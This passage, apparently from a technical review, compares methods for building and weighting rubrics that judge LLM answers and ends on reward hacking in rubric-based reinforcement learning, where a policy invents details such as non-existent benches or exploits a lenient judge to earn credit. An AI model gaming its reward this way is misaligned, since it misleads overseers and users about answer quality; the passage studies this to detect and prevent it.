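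The bound is too loose to predict actual error rates. For the two uncorrelated criteria, it limits the judge's error rate to at most 96 percent. Lowering it below 50 percent takes 35 criteria, even when they are uncorrelated.

A positive edge doesn't guarantee that a criterion helps. A criterion with an edge of 0.4 and a variance of 1 has a ratio of 0.16. Adding an uncorrelated criterion with an edge of 0.1 and the same weight lowers the ratio to 0.125, because the second criterion adds as much noise as the first but much less signal. With the best weights, adding it would instead raise the ratio to 0.17.

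### Weights without labels

The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, but a developer needs labels to estimate the edges. RRD instead uses Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a list of ones. This removes the correlations between criteria and then weights the resulting dimensions equally. Uncorrelated criteria with equal variances keep equal weights. Three nearly identical criteria, like those about tone in the cake example, would together still count about 1.7 times as much as an independent criterion, down from three times with equal weights.

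The researchers prove that these weights have the best worst case when all that is known about the edges is that none is negative once the correlations are removed. That worst case is still poor, because if one dimension carries all the signal, a rubric with m criteria reaches only 1/m of the best possible ratio, or 5 percent for twenty criteria. The theorem also doesn't cover the choice of criteria. Eight sample answers are too few to determine the correlations among twenty criteria, because the estimated Σ would have no inverse without further adjustment.

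The table shows accuracy in percent on JudgeBench and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a set of 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
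| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, correlation-based weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The JudgeBench test used 350 pairs, so the difference between 72.4 and 73.3 percent is only three pairs. PPE provides better evidence for the correlation-based weights, which beat equal weights by more than two points with both judges.

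Much of the gain on JudgeBench came from the sample answers. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, the best version of RRD scored 62.3 percent instead of 73.3. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, and Gemini probably got some right that GPT-4o got wrong. The instructions forbid criteria that answer the question, but they give "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as an example of a good criterion. Some of Gemini's correct answers may therefore have reached the judge through the rubric.

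Training with RRD as the reward also raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 77.9 to 82.8 percent on BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended tasks with their own grading criteria. Training with a judge that had no rubric raised the score to 78.5 percent.

Building these rubrics takes many model calls. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt RRD from its published description and ran it on the 1,147 prompts in RubricBench. They needed 9,176 sample answers, 1,147 calls to propose criteria, 13,981 to split them and 273,232 verdicts on the samples, or about 259 calls per prompt before the judge compared any test pairs. Their version scored 57.6 percent, only 2.4 points more than the same judge without a rubric. They built it as a baseline for their own method, and some of its settings differed from the original's, so the low score may not be entirely due to RRD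 itself.

### Learning a bank of criteria

Sun and colleagues argue that language models tend to write criteria that describe good answers in general, but a judge needs criteria that separate two answers of similar quality. They borrow an idea from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), builds one bank of criteria for all prompts and learns which ones to use for each prompt.

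The training data are 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3. For each pair, a language model proposes two to six criteria that the preferred answer meets better than the other. The judge then compares the answers on each criterion in the bank. Criterion i's result z_i is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answers meet it, plus or minus 0.25 for the answer the judge considers better on that criterion. The overall margin between answers A and B is

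$$F(x, A, B) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, A, B)$$

The global weight w_i measures how much a criterion matters across all prompts, and it can't be negative. The selector α(x) is a small network that takes the frequencies of words and two-word phrases in the prompt as input. It gives most criteria exactly 0 and divides a total of 1 among the rest.

For the walking tour, suppose the selector gives 0.7 to avoiding stairs and 0.3 to listing opening times, with global weights of 2 and 1. Answer A wins clearly on the first criterion and loses clearly on the second, so the z values are 1.25 and −1.25. The margin is 1.75 − 0.375 = 1.375, so SVR correctly ranks A higher.

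Training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−F)), plus a penalty when the selector picks criteria with similar wording. The first term is the loss for a scalar reward model with F in place of the gap between scores. Pairs whose margin is large enough for a support vector machine to ignore still have a small influence on this loss.

After each round of training, the program collects the pairs with a margin of 0.2 or less. For each pair, a language model writes a new answer that is plausible but worse than the preferred one. The program picks the rejected answer that comes closest to beating the preferred one, and the model proposes criteria to distinguish the two. The program then removes low-weight criteria from the bank unless the selector often uses them or they help with these difficult pairs. After three rounds, the bank holds 1,024 criteria.

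To judge a new pair, SVR picks six criteria from the bank based only on the prompt. The selector usually gives weight to just a few, so the program fills the remaining places with dissimilar criteria, each with a weight of 1.

| Rubric, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge | Accuracy on RubricBench (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2 |
| Written by the judge for each prompt | 59.0 |
| SVR | 82.8 |
| Written by people for each prompt | 83.1 |

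SVR reduced the gap to human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3 without rediscovering the human criteria. The two kinds of rubric led to different outcomes on 27 percent of pairs. SVR alone was right on 152 pairs, the human rubrics alone were right on 155, and both were wrong on 42. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 33 pairs.

The number of criteria made little difference when Sun and colleagues tried seven settings on RubricBench. Accuracy was 81.5 percent with one criterion, 82.8 with six (the best setting), 81.2 with eight and 82.6 with twelve. With eight, the gap to human rubrics would have been 1.9 points. The learned weights mattered far more. When the researchers kept the six criteria but gave each a weight of 1, accuracy fell to 64.3 percent.

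It is surprising that a single criterion, picked by a network that sees only word frequencies, can raise accuracy from 55.2 to 81.5 percent. Nor do the criteria seem closely matched to the prompts. According to Sun and colleagues' counts, the selector used the bank's 27 science criteria only twice on the whole benchmark and its 159 code criteria only 32 times, yet accuracy was above 82 percent in both areas. (The counts are hard to interpret, because they add up to 45,693, while six criteria for each of 1,147 prompts would make 6,882.)

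RubricBench's longer wrong answers may partly explain this, since a general criterion against unrequested material could often correctly penalize them. SVR hardly helped on ordinary benchmarks, averaging 87.2 percent across the parts of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, compared with 87.0 percent for the same judge without a rubric. On RewardBench 2, it raised accuracy on precise instructions from 67.5 to 81.9 percent but lowered accuracy on safety from 83.3 to 72.4 percent. Only 33 of the criteria in the bank concern safety.

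The bank also lacks a criterion for whether an answer does what the user asked. When one user asked for a self-introduction to be polished, SVR ranked a neat list of suggestions above the revised text.

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. Asking what makes a good answer, instead of what separates the two answers, lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. Drawing new criteria from all pairs instead of the difficult ones lowered it by 5.2 points, removing the invented answers by 3.8, and removing the penalty for similar wording by 1.7. Scoring each answer separately, as is usual when computing a reward for training, lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

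The bank worked with other judges without retraining, although GPT-OSS-120B had supplied all the verdicts used to build it.

| Judge, accuracy on RubricBench (%) | SVR | No rubric | Judge's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3 | 56.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.4 | 63.7 | 57.6 |

This is stronger evidence of transfer than Inverse Constitutional AI provided, since its principles failed with a weaker judge. But Sun and colleagues tested transfer on only one benchmark and haven't used SVR to train a policy.

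### Removing criteria with a penalty

SVR keeps a large bank of criteria and picks from it for every prompt, whereas *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) learns one short general rubric for judging generated images. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred one image in each pair and turns its explanations into criteria. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then scores each image on each criterion, using the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score.

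Let Δs_j be the preferred image's score on criterion j minus the other image's score. The weights come from

$$\min_{w}\ \lambda\sum_j |w_j| \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\!\left(1+e^{-\sum_j w_j\,\Delta s_j^{(i)}}\right)$$

where M is the number of pairs. (The published formula omits a minus sign and, taken literally, would favour wrong rankings.) The second term is the usual loss for preference pairs. The first is an ℓ1 penalty, which charges λ for each unit of weight and so sets many weights to exactly zero.

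Let p_i be the probability that the current rubric gives to the wrong image in pair i. The weight of criterion j moves away from zero only if the absolute value of the sum of p_i·Δs_j over all pairs is greater than λ. Kao and colleagues use 256 pairs and settings equivalent to λ = 1. Before any criterion has a weight, every p_i is 0.5. Suppose a criterion favours the preferred image by 0.1 on 150 pairs and the other image by 0.1 on 106. The sum is 2.2, so the criterion gets some weight. With a split of 133 to 123, the sum would be 0.5 and the weight would stay at zero.

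The same rule reduces repetition. Once the rubric ranks a pair confidently, p_i is close to zero and the pair adds little to any sum, so a paraphrase of an existing criterion contributes little. If two criteria always get identical scores, the penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them. Both may stay in the rubric, but they share one weight, whereas equal weighting would count each in full.

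The program keeps the 20 criteria with the largest positive weights. It then shows Gemini 16 pairs that this rubric ranks wrongly, and Gemini identifies what the rubric missed and writes new criteria. The rubric gets some of these pairs wrong by a small margin and others by a large one, and in some pairs both images score highly. The program uses each pair at most four times, because a pair that is repeatedly ranked wrongly may be mislabeled. It adds the new criteria to the 20 it kept and fits the weights again. After ten rounds, it returns the rubric that did best on separate validation pairs.

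On MMRB2, a set of 1,000 image pairs labelled by experts, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 62.5 percent accuracy with a rubric learned from HPDv3. Without a rubric, it reached 59.4 percent when it compared the images directly and 26.5 percent when it rated them separately. Most of the rubric's gain over separate rating comes from breaking ties, since separate rating would reach 58.0 percent if each tie counted as half right. HPSv3, a scalar reward model trained on the full dataset, also reached 59.4 percent. With 1,000 pairs, a difference of three points could partly be due to chance. Gemini reached 71.4 percent with the best learned rubric and 70.8 percent with direct comparison.

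Kao and colleagues also adapted Auto-Rubric, which selects criteria for variety, to the same images and judge. It scored 57.5 percent, five points less than their own method, but the two methods differ in more than how they select criteria. An ablation starts from AutoRule, which extracts rules from a model's explanations and weights them equally, and adds one component at a time. Its results suggest that selection accounts for less than half of the gain.

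| Accuracy on MMRB2 (%) | Learned from HPDv3 | Learned from PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRule | 59.1 | 56.4 |
| + penalty, negative weights allowed | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| + positive weights only | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| + more rounds, using random pairs | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| + more rounds, using misranked pairs | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| + varied starting pairs | 62.5 | 62.4 |

Here, finding better candidate criteria added 2.4 and 4.2 points, more than the 1.0 and 1.8 points gained from selecting and weighting the criteria.

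The paper emphasises that its method needs only 256 labelled pairs. That count excludes the validation pairs and the preference data used to train the existing reward model that helped select the 256.

The rubric also improved an image generator when used as a reward. For each of 20 prompts, thirty people picked the best of four images, one from each version of the generator. They chose the version trained with AutoRubric-T2I 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The reported margin of error, about four points, was calculated as if all 600 choices were independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty from using only 20 prompts.

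### Deciding which criteria to judge during training

Even a short rubric requires many verdicts to apply. If a policy generates 8 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and each prompt's rubric has 20 criteria, judging every criterion separately takes 160,000 verdicts per pass through the prompts.

Many of those verdicts don't affect training. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52 and 81 percent of criteria got the same verdict on every answer in a group. Under a weighted sum, such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward in the group, so GRPO's advantages don't change. A developer who could identify these criteria in advance could skip more than half of the judging without changing the training signal.

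Rubric Response Theory (RRT) tries to predict which verdicts will be informative. It assumes that each answer has a single hidden quality z_i and that the probability of meeting criterion j is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j\,(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the standard normal probability defined earlier. The difficulty b_j is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a_j controls how quickly that chance rises. An answer one unit above the difficulty meets the criterion 84 percent of the time if a_j is 1, and 98 percent of the time if a_j is 2. A small network predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it can keep learning from new verdicts as the policy changes.

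The reward for an answer is its most probable quality given its verdicts, assuming that qualities follow a normal distribution before any judging. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards if they meet different criteria.

Fisher information measures how much a verdict is expected to reveal about quality:

$$I_j(z) = \frac{a_j^2\,\phi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\,\big(1-\Phi(u)\big)}, \qquad u = a_j(z - b_j)$$

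φ is the height of the normal curve. The numerator is the square of how fast the chance of meeting the criterion changes with quality, and the denominator is the variance of the verdict. The information is therefore squared signal divided by noise, like RRD's ratio. With a_j equal to 1, it is 0.64 when the chance of meeting the criterion is 50 percent, 0.34 when it is 90 percent and 0.07 when it is 99 percent.

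For each group of answers, RRT adds up each remaining criterion's information across the answers, using its current estimates of their quality. The judge checks every answer against the criterion with the highest total, and RRT updates its estimates. This repeats until the budget runs out.

Sorting criteria by information would find the best set if verdicts depended only on a single known quality, as in the exam-scoring model described earlier. Real criteria overlap, so adding up their information counts paraphrases twice. Yazdani and colleagues found that estimated quality explained 73 to 85 percent of the dependence between verdicts, and that the unexplained part was concentrated among criteria with similar wording. A single quality also fits poorly when a rubric asks for both brevity and detail, since an answer may do better on one by doing worse on the other.

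The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets, with either all of the criteria or only some judged in each run. The table gives the average share of available points earned.

| Reward | Criteria judged | Points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | all | 73.8 |
| Weighted sum | random half | 71.4 |
| RRT | all | 75.2 |
| RRT | 80 percent, by information | 74.9 |
| RRT | half, by information | 73.9 |
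| RRT | random half | 73.2 |

RRT matched ordinary training with half the judging, which in the example would save 80,000 of the 160,000 verdicts. But RRT also turns verdicts into rewards differently, and that accounts for much of this result. Choosing criteria by information scored only 0.7 points more than choosing them at random, and 1.3 points less than judging all of them with the same reward. Each condition had only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

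The result may also depend on the policy. With full judging and a network that kept learning during training, RRT beat the weighted sum by 1.7 points in the share of criteria met on Qwen3.5-4B. It was 0.2 points behind on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points ahead on Llama-3.1-8B. Because RRT had little or no advantage on those last two models, halving the budget might leave it behind ordinary training there.

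A stricter test measures how closely the advantages from partial judging correlate with those from the full rubric. To reach an average correlation of 95 percent, RRT had to judge 79 percent of the criteria, and random selection 90 percent. In the example, that is about 126,000 verdicts for RRT and 144,000 for random selection.

On the medical and science datasets, halving the budget reduced judging time by about 49 percent and total training time per step by 24 to 29 percent. Total time fell by less because the policy still had to generate every answer.

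### Costs and guarantees

The last column below uses the same example of 8,000 answers and counts one verdict per criterion for each answer. Putting several criteria in one call, as SVR does when it compares pairs, would reduce the number of calls.

| Method | What it tries to improve | Preference labels | Cost before use | Verdicts for 8,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRD | ratio of signal to noise | none | about 259,000 calls for 1,000 prompts | 160,000 with 20 criteria |
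| SVR | logistic loss on pairs | 36,591 pairs | about 20 GPU-hours | 48,000 with 6 criteria |
| AutoRubric-T2I | logistic loss plus a penalty | 256 pairs, plus validation | 200,000 to 220,000 calls | 160,000 with 20 criteria |
| RRT | information about quality | none | 1 to 8 GPU-hours per dataset, plus the rubrics | 80,000 at half budget |

RRD's cost grows with the number of prompts, and for 1,000 prompts it exceeds the cost of judging every answer once. SVR and AutoRubric-T2I select their criteria once and can reuse them on any number of similar prompts. RRT needs a rubric from another source, so a developer could combine it with RRD.

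AutoRubric-T2I comes closest to an exact solution. For a fixed pool of criteria, its objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one and a standard solver can find the best weights. It penalizes the total size of the weights instead of the number of criteria, which avoids the computationally hard problem of choosing the best set of a fixed size. It then keeps only the 20 largest positive weights, which departs from the exact solution. A large weight also doesn't always mean a criterion is important, because a criterion whose scores barely vary needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

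The guarantee doesn't extend to criteria outside the pool. Kao and colleagues cite a proof that a similar procedure converges when it adds new candidates at random from the full space, but a language model generates their own candidates to fix particular errors. Sun and colleagues state that the guarantees for support vector machines don't carry over to SVR.

None of the four papers appears to compare its rubric with the best subset of the candidate criteria it was chosen from. AutoRubric-T2I already stores the scores needed for this comparison. With 256 pairs and a modest pool of candidates, an integer program might find the best 20 criteria, or at least show how much the penalty reduces accuracy.

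## Whether any finite rubric can be enough

A developer who finds the best rubric in a pool still doesn't know whether any rubric could capture what people value. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that every fixed rubric fails for some possible preferences, because for any finite set of criteria there is a "true reward" uncorrelated with every weighted sum of them. Chen and colleagues' survey presents this as a fundamental limit on rubrics, but the theorem's premises make it less restrictive for real rubrics than that suggests.

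### Two criteria and four answers

Suppose someone asks for a thank-you note to a colleague. They accept a formal note or a casual one, but dislike a mixture of the two. The rubric has two criteria, "The greeting is formal" and "The closing is formal", with weights w₁ and w₂.

| Note | Formal greeting | Formal closing | Rubric score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | w₁ + w₂ | 1 |
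| 2 | 1 | 0 | w₁ | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | w₂ | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two good notes have an average score of (w₁ + w₂)/2, and so do the two bad ones. The correlation between score and reward is therefore zero whatever the weights. No choice of weights correctly ranks more than two of the four pairs that contain one good note and one bad one. With positive weights, for example, note 1 scores higher than both bad notes, but note 4 scores lower than both.

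A judge that considers the two verdicts together could get every pair right, because the reward is 1 exactly when the verdicts agree. The reward is R = 1 − 2v₁ − 2v₂ + 4v₁v₂, and a weighted sum of the verdicts has no v₁v₂ term. The developer could also add the criterion "The greeting and the closing match in tone", which reproduces the reward by itself.

The general proof treats each criterion c_i and the reward R as functions of a prompt and an answer. After subtracting their averages, n criteria span a space of at most n dimensions. If the space of possible rewards has more dimensions than that, it contains a reward at right angles to all the criteria, which means zero covariance with each. For that reward,

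$$\min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R - \textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i c_i - \beta\big)^2\Big] = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

where the α_i are weights and β is a constant. The best weighted sum predicts no better than a constant guess, even if the developer picks the weights after learning R.

Gupta and colleagues state the theorem for any collection of prompts and answers, but it holds only if the collection is large enough. With N equally likely prompt-answer pairs, rewards vary in N − 1 dimensions, so N − 1 independent criteria cover all of them. For the four notes, rewards vary in three dimensions, and the criterion about matching tone covers the third. The number of possible texts is enormous, so this condition hardly matters in practice.

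### What the theorem assumes

The proof starts with a rubric and then constructs a reward that has zero correlation with its criteria. A different rubric could still capture that reward, because a single criterion could match it exactly. People's preferences also aren't constructed to be uncorrelated with a rubric. If one criterion is "The answer is factually accurate", a reward with zero correlation has to be as high on average for inaccurate answers as for accurate ones, and few people have preferences like that.

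Chen and colleagues add that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric matches the true reward approaches zero. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it assigns no probabilities to rewards. If the reward were equally likely to point in any direction in the space, n criteria would explain on average n/(N − 1) of its variance across N answers, or 2 percent for 20 criteria and 1,001 answers. But a reward drawn this way would score two nearly identical answers as if they were unrelated.

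The survey also uses the theorem to argue that scalar rewards are bound to fail. But the true reward in the theorem is itself a scalar, so some scalar function matches it perfectly. We can also treat the output of any trained reward model as a single criterion, so the theorem applies to reward models just as it does to rubrics and gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

A rubric can also rank answers well when its scores have zero correlation with the true reward. Suppose the two answers to one prompt have rubric scores of 0 and 1 and true rewards of 1 and 2, while the two answers to another prompt have scores of 1 and 2 and rewards of 0 and 1. The correlation over all four answers is zero, yet the better answer to each prompt gets the higher score. GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so training on this rubric would move the policy toward better answers.

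A rubric that is fixed across prompts can still treat them differently, because a criterion in the theorem can depend on the prompt as well as the answer. With a perfect judge, the criterion "The answer is the one this user would prefer" would match the true reward, but it would be useless because it leaves the whole decision to the judge. The practical question is whether a short rubric can have criteria narrow enough to check reliably.

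The theorem still applies when a system writes new criteria for each prompt. Once the developer has fixed the criteria writer and the judge, the system assigns a score to every prompt and answer, or an average score if its output varies between runs. That score counts as one criterion, so some reward has zero correlation with it. Gupta and colleagues conjecture informally that adaptive criteria avoid the problem, but in their sketch the system searches for features that correlate with the new reward, which requires information about that reward. Preference labels provide such information, and prompts often do too, since a request for a short email implies that brevity matters. How much prompt-specific criteria help has to be tested experimentally.

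The last premise is that the verdicts are combined linearly. Dropping it solves the problem with the thank-you notes, but not with finite rubrics in general. With m yes-or-no criteria, answers fall into at most 2^m groups with identical verdicts: four groups for two criteria and 1,048,576 for twenty. Any rule that uses only the verdicts gives every answer in a group the same score, even if some are better than others.

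Some nonlinear rules don't even help with the notes. The item response model that Yazdani and colleagues use assumes that meeting a criterion always indicates higher quality, but a formal greeting improves the note only if the closing is formal too. A set-conditioned judge is less constrained because it reads the notes as well as the criteria, although it may still miss a mismatch between greeting and closing.

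### Criteria written for each prompt

CARMO, short for Context-Aware Reward Modeling, asks a language model to write criteria for each prompt before judging the answers. The paper's example is a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A policy trained on data in which answers with lists were often preferred might return a shallow bulleted outline. A general preference for organised answers might reward that outline, but criteria about depth of explanation would count against it.

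CARMO can write the criteria and judge an answer in one call, or use a separate call for each step. With a single call, it may judge two answers to the same prompt by different criteria. The two-call version avoids this by writing the criteria once and applying them to every answer. It scored higher on almost every part of RewardBench with GPT-4o as the judge.

A further theorem in the paper is false as stated. It holds that a rubric containing only criteria related to the true reward always predicts that reward better than a rubric of equal length that includes some unrelated ones. But a rubric with one unrelated criterion and one that equals the true reward predicts perfectly, so it beats any two related criteria that together predict it imperfectly. The theorem would need a further condition, for example that the first rubric keeps all the useful criteria of the second and adds new information.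 Even then, applying it to CARMO would assume that CARMO writes relevant criteria, which is what needs to be shown. Gupta and colleagues describe the theorems as insight into how simpler methods fail, not as a refutation of those methods in real settings.

Their experiments test this more directly. In one baseline, the judge is told to consider a fixed list of qualities: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. In another, the judge gets no criteria and must choose without giving any explanation. The averages below weight RewardBench's four categories equally.

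| Judge, accuracy on RewardBench (%) | No criteria, average | Fixed list, average | CARMO, average | Fixed list, hard chat | CARMO, hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 | 67.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.9 | 84.6 | 90.3 | 65.6 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 90.7 | 92.2 | 80.4 | 82.4 |

CARMO beat the fixed list by less than two points with Llama and GPT-4o, and made almost no difference with GPT-4. Most of GPT-4o-mini's large gain came from the hard chat prompts, where GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the much stronger GPT-4o. That result is odd enough that it needs to be replicated. The comparison with a judge given no criteria is less informative, because CARMO's judge had criteria and could also reason before deciding.

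Results on three other tests were similar. On HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4o scored 93.3 percent with CARMO and 88.5 percent with the fixed list. On AlpacaEval, GPT-3.5 scored slightly lower with CARMO, at 53.8 percent against 54.3 percent. So on most of these tests, a fixed list of six familiar qualities, chosen without any data, did nearly as well as new criteria for every prompt.

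Gupta and colleagues also used CARMO to relabel UltraFeedback, whose original labels came from GPT-4 scores on fixed qualities such as honesty. They then trained policies on each set of labels with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the new labels raised the length-adjusted win rate from 16.6 to 18.0 percent for Mistral-7B and from 16.9 to 19.3 percent for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4-turbo produced the new labels, so some of the improvement may come from using a better labelling model.

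CARMO's criteria can change from one run to the next, and writing them takes many extra tokens. To reduce this overhead, CARMO trained Llama 2 models to imitate GPT-4's criteria and judgments. The 13-billion-parameter version averaged 83.8 percent on HHH Alignment, higher than GPT-3.5 scored with any of the three methods tested on it. Later reward models still use one set of criteria per prompt. *CE-RM* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter judge this way on about 5,700 examples and reports better reinforcement learning results, though it also changed the training method.

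### The case for a small set

*Auto-Rubric* takes the opposite view, that "human preferences are governed by a compact set of latent rubrics". *Auto-Rubric as Reward* relies on a similar idea when it reuses one rubric for every image prompt. Some evidence supports this view. The HelpSteer3 rubric came from general conversations, yet it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RM-Bench by 2.6 points in mathematics, 2.1 in code and 6.6 in chat. Sun and colleagues' shared bank also came close to human-written rubrics, although its selector chose different criteria for different prompts.

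Auto-Rubric's main argument is that its pool saturated at about 60 criteria, but this shows at most that later criteria resembled earlier ones in embedding space, not that the criteria explain people's choices. One model wrote all the candidates in answer to the same kind of question, so it may have begun repeating its own phrases while some of people's reasons were still missing. If someone preferred a tour plan for its dry humour, the model might have attributed the choice to "clear and engaging writing". The new criterion would look like a repeat, and the real reason would never enter the pool.

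Similarly worded criteria can also have different requirements. "The information is accurate" applies to both drug doses and castle opening times, but a judge needs different knowledge to check each. Many of HealthBench's physician-written criteria might fit under a few headings such as accuracy and completeness, but those headings alone wouldn't tell a judge which symptom should send a patient to hospital. *Auto-Rubric* acknowledges that rubrics from general chat may miss what matters in specialised areas, such as deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards.

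These views are easier to reconcile if there are few general concerns and many specific criteria, as in Shan and Shao's Bayesian notation.

A better test of completeness would add criteria one at a time, measure accuracy on new pairs, and examine the pairs the rubric still ranks wrongly. If a person could write a criterion that corrected some of those errors and also worked on further pairs, the rubric was incomplete. With Auto-Rubric's criteria, Qwen3-235B still got 13.5 percent of RewardBench 2 wrong. Those errors could come from missing criteria, a judge that misapplied good ones, or doubtful labels, and the benchmark score doesn't distinguish between them.

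### Taste and disagreement

Both CARMO's theorem and Auto-Rubric's objective assume that each answer has one true standing. But two people may prefer different endings to the same story, and a rubric that ignores who is reading can't match both preferences.

Disagreement among labelers limits a rubric's accuracy, however many criteria it has. In the InstructGPT study, two labelers agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. If, on every pair, 84 percent of labelers preferred the same response, two labelers picked at random would agree about 73 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). A rubric that always predicted the majority's choice would then match a random labeler 84 percent of the time. If everyone instead agreed on 46 percent of pairs and split evenly on the rest, two labelers would still agree 73 percent of the time, but even the best possible rubric would match a random labeler only 73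 percent of the time.

If the labelers choose independently, every other pattern of disagreement gives a limit within this range. Taking the majority of several labels per pair would reduce errors from carelessness but also hide differences in taste.

Pooling labels can even remove a criterion that matters to everyone. If half the labelers want brief answers and half want detailed ones, "The answer is brief" matches only about half the labels, so a program that selects criteria by agreement with the labels would discard it as uninformative. Separate rubrics for the two groups would keep the criterion in one and its opposite in the other. The reversed-label experiment with Inverse Constitutional AI suggests that a program can extract criteria for unusual preferences, but the experiment used 65 labeled pairs, and few users would label that many to get their own rubric.

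Sometimes people share a standard but can't divide it into separate criteria. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a test based on expert legal work in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the order of quality, while comparing answers directly gave 0.908. Direct comparison evidently captured something consistent that the rubric missed.

When many answers are acceptable, criteria for faults may be easier to write than criteria for strengths. The survey describes Implicit Error Counting, a method by Ikezogwo and colleagues that scores an answer by what it gets wrong. Readers who disagree about the best ending to a story may still agree that a dead character shouldn't return without explanation. With such criteria, a grader can reject a faulty ending but can't choose between two sound ones that appeal to different readers.

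## What happens when a model is trained against the rubric

The selection methods described so far test criteria on existing answers. A rubric can rank every recorded pair correctly and still be a poor training target, because during reinforcement learning the policy may learn to write answers unlike any in those pairs.

### Answers the pairs never contained

Suppose the walking-tour rubric keeps only its criteria about places to sit, stairs and a starting point, and ranks every recorded pair of tour plans correctly. During training, the policy learns to mention a bench at each stop, which earns credit for places to sit whether or not the bench exists. It also learns that it can add a page of extra detail without losing points. Its score keeps rising because no criterion measures accuracy or length.

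The criterion "Every bench mentioned in the answer exists" would help if the judge could check it. But if no recorded answer contains an invented bench, both answers in every pair meet the criterion. It then adds nothing to the number of correct pairs, an ℓ1 penalty gives it a weight of zero, and Inverse Constitutional AI discards it as relevant to too few pairs. Selecting criteria on past answers therefore tends to remove safeguards against faults that haven't occurred yet. Auto-Rubric's DPO experiment was unlikely to expose this weakness because its answers were fixed.

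### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

A policy can earn an undeserved reward because the judge makes a mistake or because the rubric omits something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, using prompt-specific rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training.

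Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine with GPT-4o-mini.

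The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions. A developer could prevent many mistakes of the first kind by splitting compound criteria, such as "The answer names a starting point and explains how to reach it", although this would require more verdicts.

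The mistakes also affected scores on an outside test, HealthBench. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the medical policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached about 0.32 and stayed there. The training reward did not show the decline, since GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until the end or close to it.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric R in its instructions, and a program measures how likely the same policy would be to write them without it:

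$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, R)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, R)}{L(y)}\right]$$

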